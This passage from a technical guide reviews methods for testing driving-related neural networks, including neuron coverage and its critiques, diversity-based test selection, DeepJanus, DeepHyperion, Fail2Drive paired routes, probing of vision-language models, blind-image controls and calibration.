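Neurons 4 to 7 respond to other things on the street, and neurons 8 to 10 respond to patterns that never occur there. None of these seven affects the score. The tester begins with street photographs that include a person in a dark coat by a white wall and a person in a light coat by a dark van. Both score 0.4, so the network detects them.

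| Images in the test set | Coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Street photographs | 70% | 0 |
| The same, plus a checkerboard | 80% | 0 |
| The same, plus coloured dots | 90% | 0 |
| The same, plus a plain purple image | 100% | 0 |
| The same, plus a person in a dark coat by a dark van | 100% | 1 |

The three meaningless images raise coverage to 100% without exposing a failure. The person in a dark coat by a dark van scores 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the network misses her. Her image doesn't raise coverage, because other photographs have already activated all three neurons. Coverage doesn't reveal this fault because it measures each neuron separately, and the fault is in how the network combines them.

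Researchers have proposed many finer measures:

| Measure | What a test set has to cover |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each of *k* sections of the range of outputs that a neuron produced in training |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above that range |
| Top-*k* coverage | Each neuron's turn among the *k* most active in its layer |
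| Top-*k* patterns | Different combinations of the most active neurons |
| Surprise coverage | Different degrees of distance from the network's responses to its training data |

For example, if a neuron's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 10 and *k* is 5, each section is 2 wide. Test images that produce 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of the five sections, or 40%. This measure describes the neuron in more detail but would still not count the image of the dark coat by the dark van as new, since all three neurons have been both on and off before. A measure that counted combinations would. But ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 combinations, and the 1,560 neurons in one of the DAVE-2 models have more than 10⁴⁶⁹, so no test set could cover more than a tiny fraction of that model's combinations.

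The result also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure without its threshold is almost useless for judging a test set. Pei and colleagues scaled the outputs of hidden layers to between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. Ten random images then covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving models. By contrast, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual failures still turned up after coverage had reached 100%.

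### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The case for coverage is based on a comparison with ordinary software. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to find the faulty ones. A test can't reveal a mistake in a line it never runs. Pei and colleagues found some evidence that neurons behave a little like lines of code. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, pairs of images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, and pairs of different digits had 46. Inputs that activate new neurons might therefore test something new.

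Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, give two reasons why neuron coverage doesn't work like code coverage. Programmers assume that inputs which run the same code will usually all work or all fail, so one test can stand for many. But a network can give different answers for two images that look the same to a person and activate nearly the same neurons. Programmers also expect more varied inputs to cover more code, but more varied images don't reliably cover more neurons.

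DeepXplore's own results leave it unclear whether the coverage goal helps to find faults. Pei and colleagues ran the program on images of digits three times with the goal and three times without. The goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements each time, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that the images became more diverse, because their average distance from the seed rose by between 7% and 30%. But that distance is the sum of the changes to the pixels, so the increase shows that the program altered the images more, not that it found more kinds of fault.

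Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that aiming for higher coverage produced test sets that revealed fewer defects, contained less natural images, and made the networks' answers more biased towards certain classes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier experiments had better results because their programs also searched for inputs that produce wrong answers. That search, rather than the coverage, probably found the failures.

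*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier study with a larger network and sharper images, and confirmed that coverage-driven generation exposed fewer defects than following the gradient towards a wrong answer. Retraining on the gradient-based failures did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven tests, so the two methods may find different defects.

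Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 image classifiers. They trained 25, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each one separately on the results of each attack to produce the other 75. One of their robustness measures estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer changes. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

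That result is weaker evidence against coverage than it appears. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network, so they compared networks rather than test sets. A tester wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage reveals more faults in a given network. Dong and colleagues came closer to this question in their second experiment. They added adversarial images to the test data and compared the rise in coverage with the gain in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any of the coverage measures.

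### Variety as an alternative

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether test sets with higher coverage, or with more varied images, revealed more faults. They used six combinations of network and dataset, with images of digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects. For each combination, they drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

To count faults rather than failures, one study grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as one fault. It tested this by retraining two networks, each on 85% of the images in a group. The retrained networks correctly classified about two thirds of the remaining images in that group, but under a third of those in other groups. The groups are therefore a reasonable but rough approximation of separate faults.

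Their best measure of variety, *geometric diversity*, needs no access to the network under test. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the formula is

diversity = determinant of (*V* × *V*ᵀ)

where each row of *V* is the list for one image. With two images and two numbers each, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists span. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so their diversity is 1. The lists (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) point in almost the same direction and span an area of 0.1, so their diversity is 0.01. Two identical images have a diversity of zero, which is why a tester has to remove duplicates first.

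Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 settings, and neuron coverage did in 2. The seven coverage measures together had 18 such correlations out of a possible 210, when chance alone would produce about five. A simpler measure of variety, based on the standard deviation of the numbers, had a significant positive correlation in 10 of the 30 settings. Another, based on how well the images compress together, took about an hour to compute for 100 images and didn't reliably rise when the researchers added new kinds of object.

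The advantage of geometric diversity is consistent but not large, and none of the data came from driving. Most of the measure's correlations with the number of faults were around 0.3, so two samples with the same diversity can differ widely in how many faults they reveal. The diversity measure and the grouping of errors also rely on the same ready-made network, which could produce a correlation by itself. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked two of the networks for this effect and found none.

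More varied samples contained more kinds of failure, but not a higher share of failures. This suits a team that can label only 1,000 of the million street images it has collected, because it would rather see 20 different faults once each than one fault 20 times.

### An attempt to repair coverage

Supporters of coverage responded to the criticism with new measures. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed one that needs no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together, then adds up the results across layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined this measure in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) and found that it lacks properties testers expect from coverage.

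Adding a test should never lower coverage, but it can when coverage is measured by the variance of a neuron's outputs. Suppose two images make a neuron output +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two more images that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the order of the tests matters. If the images with +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores the other two and the result is 100. If the images with +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after the other two. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of six combinations of network and data. The gap between the highest and lowest values ranged from 0.84% to 10.42%. The last layer also accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case, although the measure was supposed to describe all the layers.

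The new criterion has no maximum either, so a tester can't tell whether a value of 3 is good or when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues think it could still guide a program that generates tests, because that only requires higher values to be better than lower ones.

Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues showed that their criterion was better than others. The comparison assumed that 10,000 ordinary images make a stronger test set than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of set on 101 deliberately damaged copies of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the damaged copies, and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images make a stronger test set, but it undermines the assumption that the ordinary images do.

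Research on coverage continues. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites criteria for networks that process sequences and others based on cause and effect, as well as the critique by Harel-Canada and colleagues. Kim and colleagues recommend judging new criteria by whether they help to find real or deliberately planted faults, and note that no good collection of real faults exists yet. Until coverage criteria pass this test, a specification shouldn't include a requirement such as "at least 95% neuron coverage", because developers could meet it by testing the network on purple squares.

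### Searching for the edge of failure

In evolutionary search, the tester describes an input with a few adjustable settings, such as the points that define the curve of a road. A program makes small random changes to these settings, keeps the most promising inputs and changes them again. The search needs only the network's outputs, not gradients or coverage, so it works even if a supplier keeps the weights secret.

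DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella published in 2020, searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one on which it fails. If only one setting varied, a tester could find such a pair by repeatedly halving the range between a value that works and one that fails. If a detector finds a pedestrian whose coat has a brightness of 0.30 but misses her at 0.10, the tester tries 0.20. If the detector misses her there too, the boundary lies between 0.20 and 0.30, so the tester tries 0.25 next.

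Halving doesn't work well with a dozen settings, because the boundary is a complicated surface. DeepJanus therefore keeps a population of pairs and scores each pair on how close it is to the boundary, how similar its two members are, and how much it differs from the pairs already found. The last criterion stops the search from finding the same part of the boundary repeatedly. Riccio and Tonella tried DeepJanus on handwritten digits and on a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator, where the settings described the shape of the road.

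A pair of similar inputs, one that passes and one that fails, is more informative than a single failure. If the car stays in its lane on a bend with a radius of 41 metres but leaves it at 39 metres, engineers can compare that limit with the bends in the operational design domain. The failure doesn't matter if every bend in the domain has a radius above 100 metres, but it matters a great deal if the domain includes ordinary roads with bends this tight.

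Each pair locates only one point on the boundary. The car may fail at 39 metres and succeed again at 35, and a different road surface or speed may move the boundary. The tester also has to check that the expected answer for each input is correct. If a handwritten 4 has gradually been changed into a 9, the network is not wrong to classify it as a 9.

### Mapping where failures cluster

DeepHyperion, a 2021 tool from a group that included Riccio and Tonella, looks for the combinations of input features that cause failures. The tester picks two or three features that a program can measure and divides their ranges into cells. The search takes an input from one cell, changes it slightly, measures its features and runs the network on it. The new input goes into the cell that matches its features. If that cell already contains an input, the search keeps whichever of the two brings the network closer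 to failure.

The result is a map. For a pedestrian detector that reports anyone with a confidence of at least 0.5, it might contain these values:

| Clothing | 10–20 m away | 20–30 m away | 30–40 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Grey | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Dark | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Each number is the lowest confidence the search found in that cell. Here the detector fails on pedestrians in dark clothing more than 20 metres away, and barely passes on those in grey at 30 to 40 metres. A team can find similar weak slices in recorded data, but the search can also create cases that the recordings lack.

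The cells contain worst cases, so the map doesn't give failure rates. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in the "dark, 20–30 m" cell could produce the same 0.47 as one that misses 1 in 2. An empty cell may mean that the combination is impossible or that the search hasn't reached it. The choice of features also limits what the map can show. If a low sun causes the failures and nobody chose the sun's position as a feature, they will be scattered over the map.

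### Images from generative models

Curves and coat colours are easy to adjust in a simulator, but its images may not look like those from a real camera. Image-generation models can help because they learn from photographs how to produce similar images. Many build each image from a list of numbers. The search changes these numbers instead of the pixels, so a small change tends to alter, for example, a car's shape or the light, and the result usually still looks like a photograph.

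The image also has to be *valid*, meaning that people recognise it as something the network should handle, and its label has to be right. A generator prompted for a street with one cyclist may add a second cyclist in the background or merge the cyclist with a lamp post. The label may then be wrong even though the detector's answer is correct.

In 2023, Riccio and Tonella studied images from five test generators. Automated validity checkers accepted 84% of the images, but some of these had the wrong expected label. The checkers agreed with 220 people 78% of the time and did worse on detailed photographs. In 2025, Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of image-generation model, using 364 human evaluations. Simple generators were good enough for handwritten digits. For varied photographs, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, produced more valid images that the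 network got wrong. Both studies tested networks that give each image one label, and there are many more ways to get a street scene with 15 objects wrong.

Even if 84% of all generated images are valid, the share of invalid images is likely to be much higher among the failures. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, of which 840 are valid, and the network fails on 5% of the valid images and 60% of the others. It then fails on 42 valid images and 96 invalid ones, so about 70% of the reported failures are worthless. Searching for failures makes this worse because distorting an image is often the easiest way to cause a wrong answer. People should therefore check the failures and not just a sample of all the images, preferably without knowing what the network answered.

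### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on what the tester has access to.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a reported failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | The weights of at least two models, and unlabelled images | At least one model is probably wrong |
| Selection by geometric diversity | A large pool of images, and labels for those selected | The model is wrong on a real image |
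| DeepJanus | Adjustable inputs, often from a simulator | A small change separates success from failure |
| DeepHyperion | The same, plus features that a program can measure | A certain combination of features contains a failure |
| Image-generation model | A generator suited to the cameras and roads, and people to check its images | The model is wrong on a plausible image |

A carmaker that buys a detector without access to its weights can't run DeepXplore on it but can compare its outputs with those of another detector on recorded video. It can also use DeepJanus or DeepHyperion if it has a simulator. A team with a million unlabelled recordings and no simulator would do better to start with geometric diversity, which doesn't raise the problem of validity.

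One valid failing image proves that the network has a fault, because the network gives a wrong answer where a right one exists, but it doesn't prove that the fault is common. If a search tries 10,000 images and 400 of them fail, that 4% is not the failure rate on the road, because the search selected for images likely to fail. To estimate the rate, the team has to count the misses among similar real cases, as it would for a weak slice. If a detector misses generated pedestrians in dark coats but finds all 300 real ones, the fault may lie in how the generator draws dark coats.

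A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The 3/*n* rule requires cases drawn at random from the operational design domain, so it does not apply to 50,000 attempts by DeepJanus. A test report should state how many inputs the program tried, which settings it could change and how far, and how many failures it found in an older version of the network with the same effort. If the same search found 30 different faults in the old version and none in the new one, there is some evidence of improvement.

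## Testing with unfamiliar scenes and for learned shortcuts

A detector that finds every pedestrian in 300 recordings may be responding partly to something that often appears with pedestrians, such as a zebra crossing. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Adding rain to the recordings won't reveal the shortcut, because the crossing stays in the picture. Testers have to separate the cue from the object, or test the network on scenes that lack the usual cues.

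### How a model learns the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example with two networks that learn to drive by imitating the same human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network waits for the light. It has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, an error known as *causal confusion*.

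A car's own past motion can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 moments, and the driver carries on as before in 980 of them and reacts to something in the other 20. A model that always repeats the last action is right 98% of the time but wrong all 20 times a reaction is needed. It would score about the same on recordings from another city, because drivers there also mostly carry on as before. Splitting the data by place prevents leakage, but it can't expose a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test sets.

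The shortcut fails when the model drives, because the model then copies its own previous actions instead of a human's. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes one result, the *inertia problem*. In recordings, a car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still from one moment to the next. The model learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

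de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from two networks of the same design that learned to drive in a realistic video game. Only one received the car's past path as an extra input. It predicted the human's actions better on recordings kept out of training, with an error measure of 0.83 against 0.99, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the factor of two is rough, but the network with the extra input also covered less distance and needed more interventions.

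This shortcut has distorted public benchmarks. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an experiment on nuScenes in which removing a planner's perception input left its scores almost unchanged. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia" and attributes it to designs that give the planning part direct access to the car's speed. Newer benchmarks are designed to make this shortcut less effective. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), NAVSIM leaves out most scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction, and a planner given only the car's own motion fails on Bench2Drive, which runs in a simulator.

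A tester can look for the shortcut by removing one input at a time and measuring how much the planned path changes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. On 120 recorded clips, removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

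Speed is a good guide to the next few seconds when nothing is in the way, so that alone doesn't prove a fault. The team therefore simulated pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. With the obstacle there, 58% of the planned paths ran into it. They then let the model drive in reconstructions of real recordings in which the car ahead stopped. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid that car, its speed was about 2 m/s lower than in a run where the other car kept going, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

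Tests on recorded data would have missed this. In 273 recorded situations with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the planned paths touched the object, because most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes where a car was still approaching an obstacle in its path at speed, since human drivers usually avoid that position. All the hazards in the experiment were simulated, and the model drove without the kind of classical safety system that NVIDIA runs beside its end-to-end system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, so the collisions are evidence only about the model and don't show how a car on sale would behave.

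### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

*Paired-scenario testing* compares the same scene with and without one change. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) applied it on a larger scale, using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic. One is a standard CARLA route, and the other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes that the standard package lacks. In one class, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, and in another, a construction site is missing its warning sign. The routes average 219 metres, short enough for most failures to have one obvious cause.

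Seven learned models and one rule-based program drove the routes, three times each. The main measure is the success rate, the share of routes that a model completes without a violation. SimLingo, a model that uses one camera and can also describe what it is doing, succeeded on 79.3% of the standard routes and 55.0% of the changed ones:

relative drop = (79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3 = 30.6%

| Model | Main input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
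|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

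The seven learned models drop by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. As with altered images, a weaker model can look better on the relative figure. Orion has the smallest drop, but four others succeed on more of the changed routes.

The expert's result of 95.3% shows that nearly all the changed routes can be driven, so the learned models did not fail because the tasks were impossible. It doesn't show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because the expert's rules can use the simulator's own data and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended them to cover the new scenarios.

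The models also rank differently on the changed routes by driving score, which gives partial credit for an imperfect drive. On Bench2Drive, where models meet the kinds of scenario they trained on, HiP-AD scores 86.8, SimLingo 85.1 and TransFuser++ 84.2. On the changed routes the order is reversed, with HiP-AD at 67.1, SimLingo at 71.7 and TransFuser++ at 75.4. A team choosing among the three by Bench2Drive score would pick the model that does worst on unfamiliar routes.

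A team that runs its own pairs of standard and changed routes should report the result of each pair as well as the two averages. Suppose a model succeeds on 79 of 100 standard routes and 55 of the 100 changed versions. In 30 pairs it fails only on the changed route, and in 6 it fails only on the standard one. If the changes made no difference, these 36 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 1,000 times. A single scenario class in Fail2Drive has only about six pairs. Even if the model failed only on the changed route in all six, chance alone would produce that result once in 64 times. Such a result is a reason to run more tests, but six pairs are too few to measure the effect of the change.

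### What triggered the manoeuvre

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four strongest learned models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. For this they combined the driving score and the success rate into one number:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

| Kind of change | Example | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
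| The car must do something new | Trucks block the whole road | 53.6% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A construction site without its cones | 33.6% |
| An unfamiliar reason to slow down | A deer crosses the road | 7.2% |
| An object that the car should ignore | A construction site beside the road | 4.4% |

The first figure, 53.6%, reflects the difficulty of the scenes as well as their unfamiliarity, because the standard route in most of those pairs is an empty road. Stopping at a row of trucks and waiting a minute for them to disappear is harder than driving along an empty street, however much a model has learned.

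The construction sites are a fairer comparison, since both routes have one. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the large sign standing. Apparently each model had learned to change lanes in response to a different part of the standard site. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually stands. A good set of tests therefore includes scenes where an obstacle appears without its usual cue, and scenes where only the cue is present.

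In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocks the road. Four of the five walls tested show a full-size photograph of a road, and the fifth shows bricks. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. In one run, SimLingo planned to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in it. The photographs can't fully explain the zeros, because the combined score is zero only if a model fails at every wall, including the brick one. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures a solid surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images.

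Other scenarios show which part of the model failed. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed unfamiliar objects in the lane, and TransFuser++ failed to detect one of them, drawing no box around it even though it was plainly visible in the lidar data. The model's combined score on these routes was 23, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. On a road blocked by large vehicles, TransFuser++ did detect a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. This was a failure of planning rather than detection, although both kinds end in a collision.

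Testers should also watch the failed runs before naming a fault. SimLingo's violations at stop signs rose from 6% to 33% of runs when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. The model recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which could be mistaken for a failure to recognise them if testers looked only at the violation rate.

### A planner that knows where everything is

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so its failures can't come from missed detections. It still has the largest relative drop of the seven models, and on fully blocked roads its combined score falls by 69.5%. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models link familiar patterns to manoeuvres instead of working out whether the space ahead is free, and the results at the construction sites support this.

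The same method can help a team whose car has separate modules. If the planner fails on a changed route, the team can repeat the run with true positions in place of the detector's output. If the planner still fails, it has a fault, and if it succeeds, the detector's errors probably caused the failure. But a fault in one module can hide a fault in the other. TransFuser++ gave its planner no box for some obstacles, so those runs don't show how the planner would have responded if it had received one.

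It is uncertain how far these results apply outside CARLA. The models in Fail2Drive learned from a small stock of simulated objects, so nearly every construction site they had seen looked the same. A model trained on recordings from fifty cities has seen a wider variety and is less likely to depend on one sign, but it may still depend on a cue that construction sites share in those cities and lack elsewhere. Fail2Drive's routes are also all on one map, its images are only roughly realistic, and its seven models are research systems, so the 22.8% does not estimate how a commercial car would perform. A carmaker can still use the same method on a test track by driving past a construction site with and without its sign.

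Fail2Drive forbids training on its new scenarios, but if developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model, their choices will gradually fit the model to those scenarios and the benchmark will lose value.

### Information that a model has but does not use

If a vision-language model gives the wrong answer about which indicator on a truck is flashing, it may not have detected the flashing light, or it may have detected the light but failed to use that information. Better image processing might fix the first fault but not the second.

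A *probe* can help tell them apart. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each of the numbers inside the model by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "left", and otherwise "right". The probe learns its weights from examples, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe can reliably tell left from right, the information is present in those numbers.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five small models, one of them in two versions. They used sets of CARLA images that were identical except for one detail, such as which indicator was on. The table compares the models' own answers with those of probes on the last layer, for objects 5 metres away. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

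| Question | Model | Model's answers correct | Probe's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which indicator is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Which indicator is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which indicator is on? | DriveFusionQA | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | InternVL3.5 | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | DriveFusionQA | 50.0% | 66.6% |

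Probes can recover information about the indicator from InternVL3.5, but the model answers questions about it no better than chance. The same is true of DriveFusionQA, which was trained specifically for driving. The pedestrian's direction is a different problem, because even the probes do poorly on it. The probes can no longer recover much about the indicator once it is 20 metres away, which is roughly a car's stopping distance from 50 km/h.

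A probe may miss information that the model holds in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, and it may find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model uses what a probe finds, Theodoridis and colleagues added the pattern that a probe had learned to the model's internal numbers. With InternVL3.5, this switched the indicator in the model's description in 26 of 31 cases, so the pattern can influence what the model writes.

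A model's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Ovis2.5 was right every time when the question listed the possible answers, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities the model gave to "left" and "right". Some apparent faults in using information may therefore be faults in handling a particular form of question, so a tester should try several forms.

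Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 can also contain information about an obstacle without using it to plan a path. A probe could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly, but the planned paths hit the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. The model's written reasoning made little difference to its plans. When the team turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.4 metres.

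The model was able to brake. When the researchers used the obstacle's true position to steer the path while the model was generating it, the car stopped in time in all 24 scenes that required braking. Testers therefore can't count an explanation such as "stopping for the vehicle ahead" as a pass and have to score the path itself.

### Answers that do not depend on the picture

A language model may also answer questions about a street without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. The researchers gave 12 models from around 2024 the original images, completely black images, and versions degraded by one of 15 problems, such as fog or a failed camera.

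Damaging the images barely affected most of the models, but the results with black images suggest that this was not because the models were robust. On multiple-choice questions about how another road user was moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% with a black image instead. Guessing would give about 33%. People scored 93.3% on the clean images, and their accuracy dropped clearly when the images were damaged.

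The models could do better than guessing because the questions contained clues. Each question included the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a car at a certain place in the front view is usually going straight. In the data set from which DriveBench took its questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers but couldn't remove every clue. Some models depended on the image. A large version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same questions when the image was black.

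The open questions were even less informative. GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do scored 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without. Another language model scored the answers, and sensible general advice such as keeping a safe distance can earn a good mark in almost any scene. When the question mentioned the damage, several models answered that they couldn't tell, but they rarely did so otherwise.

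These models are old, but the control is easy to run on any new one. The tester asks every question a second time with a black image. Only the difference between the two scores can count as evidence that the model used the picture. A score that stays steady in fog means little if it stays just as steady with a black image.

In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find the step at which a model's answer goes wrong. Their 6,650 questions about 1,295 street images cover objects, then the whole scene, then the decision. GPT-4.1 had the best average of the 11 models in the main comparison. It scored 92.5% on weather and light, 67.5% on which object matters most, 57.0% on the best action and 46.4% on special circumstances such as roadworks or an accident. Scores for objects and decisions were only weakly related, so a model that names the right object may still choose the wrong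 action.

The models also had to explain their answers, and Tang and colleagues sorted the mistakes in these explanations into nine classes. The most common in the two versions of Qwen they analysed were faulty logic, overlooked features such as a turn signal, and invented objects. The other six were relying too much on the text or the image, misjudging positions, drawing conclusions from too little of the scene, handling rare situations badly, wavering between similar actions, and setting the wrong priorities.

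The classes are useful for sorting failures, but they describe what a model wrote, and Alpamayo-1.5 shows that a model's actions do not always match its written reasoning. The classes are also hard to assign. A model that Tang and colleagues trained to label the explanations matched the human labels exactly in only 65% of cases.

Drive-P2D also includes a paired test, with 60 pairs of scenes that look alike. A small version of LLaVA chose the best action in 45% of the individual images but was never right on both images of a pair. If its successes were independent, it would have been right on both in about 20% of pairs (0.45 × 0.45). Accuracy averaged over single images can't reveal this failure. One explanation is that the model gives both images the same answer when the right answers differ, so it can get at most one of them right.

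### Objects that belong to no known class

A detector usually chooses from a fixed list of classes. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the list has no class for mattresses, the detector may call it something else or report nothing. Benchmarks for unknown objects therefore test the simpler task of deciding whether each pixel belongs to something the network has not learned.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is probably SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021. One part contains photographs of unusual things, such as animals and odd vehicles, in many settings, and another contains obstacles on the road ahead. A method scores each pixel for strangeness, and the benchmark reports the average precision over all pixels and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels.

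The simplest method flags the pixels where an ordinary network is least confident. Its average precision on the photographs of unusual things is about 28%. Newer methods that also train on pasted-in objects, including RbA (2023) and UNO (2024), score above 90%.

A method with a high pixel-level score can still make dangerous errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an image of 2 million pixels has about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels, enough to cover a square of 141 by 141 pixels. If they form one patch in the car's lane, the car may brake unnecessarily. Large objects also dominate a count of pixels. A nearby cow may cover 50,000 pixels and a car battery 60 metres away only 100, so a method can miss the battery completely and its score will barely drop. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore scores whole objects too, and a tester should look at the object-level score first, broken down by distance.

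An object's unfamiliarity also doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar objects, for example, rejected many images of a man in work clothes. Treating unfamiliar objects as false alarms can make the car less safe, while treating them as obstacles can make it stop for a plastic bag. The specification has to state what the car should do with an unknown object before anyone can judge whether detecting it is a success.

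Teams with lidar can search for missed objects without labels. A program finds groups of lidar points that rise above the road surface in the car's path and checks whether the network reported anything there. A person then inspects each group without a report. This method would have caught the obstacle that TransFuser++ overlooked. It won't find a flat object or a hole in the road, and spray from other cars will cause false alarms.

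### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Many systems rely on the network's confidence to decide when to be careful. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. To measure this, a tester sorts the reports into groups by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each group with the share of correct reports. Here is an example with 200 reports from a pedestrian detector:

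| Confidence | Reports | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of reports:

(40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.06) / 200 = 0.07

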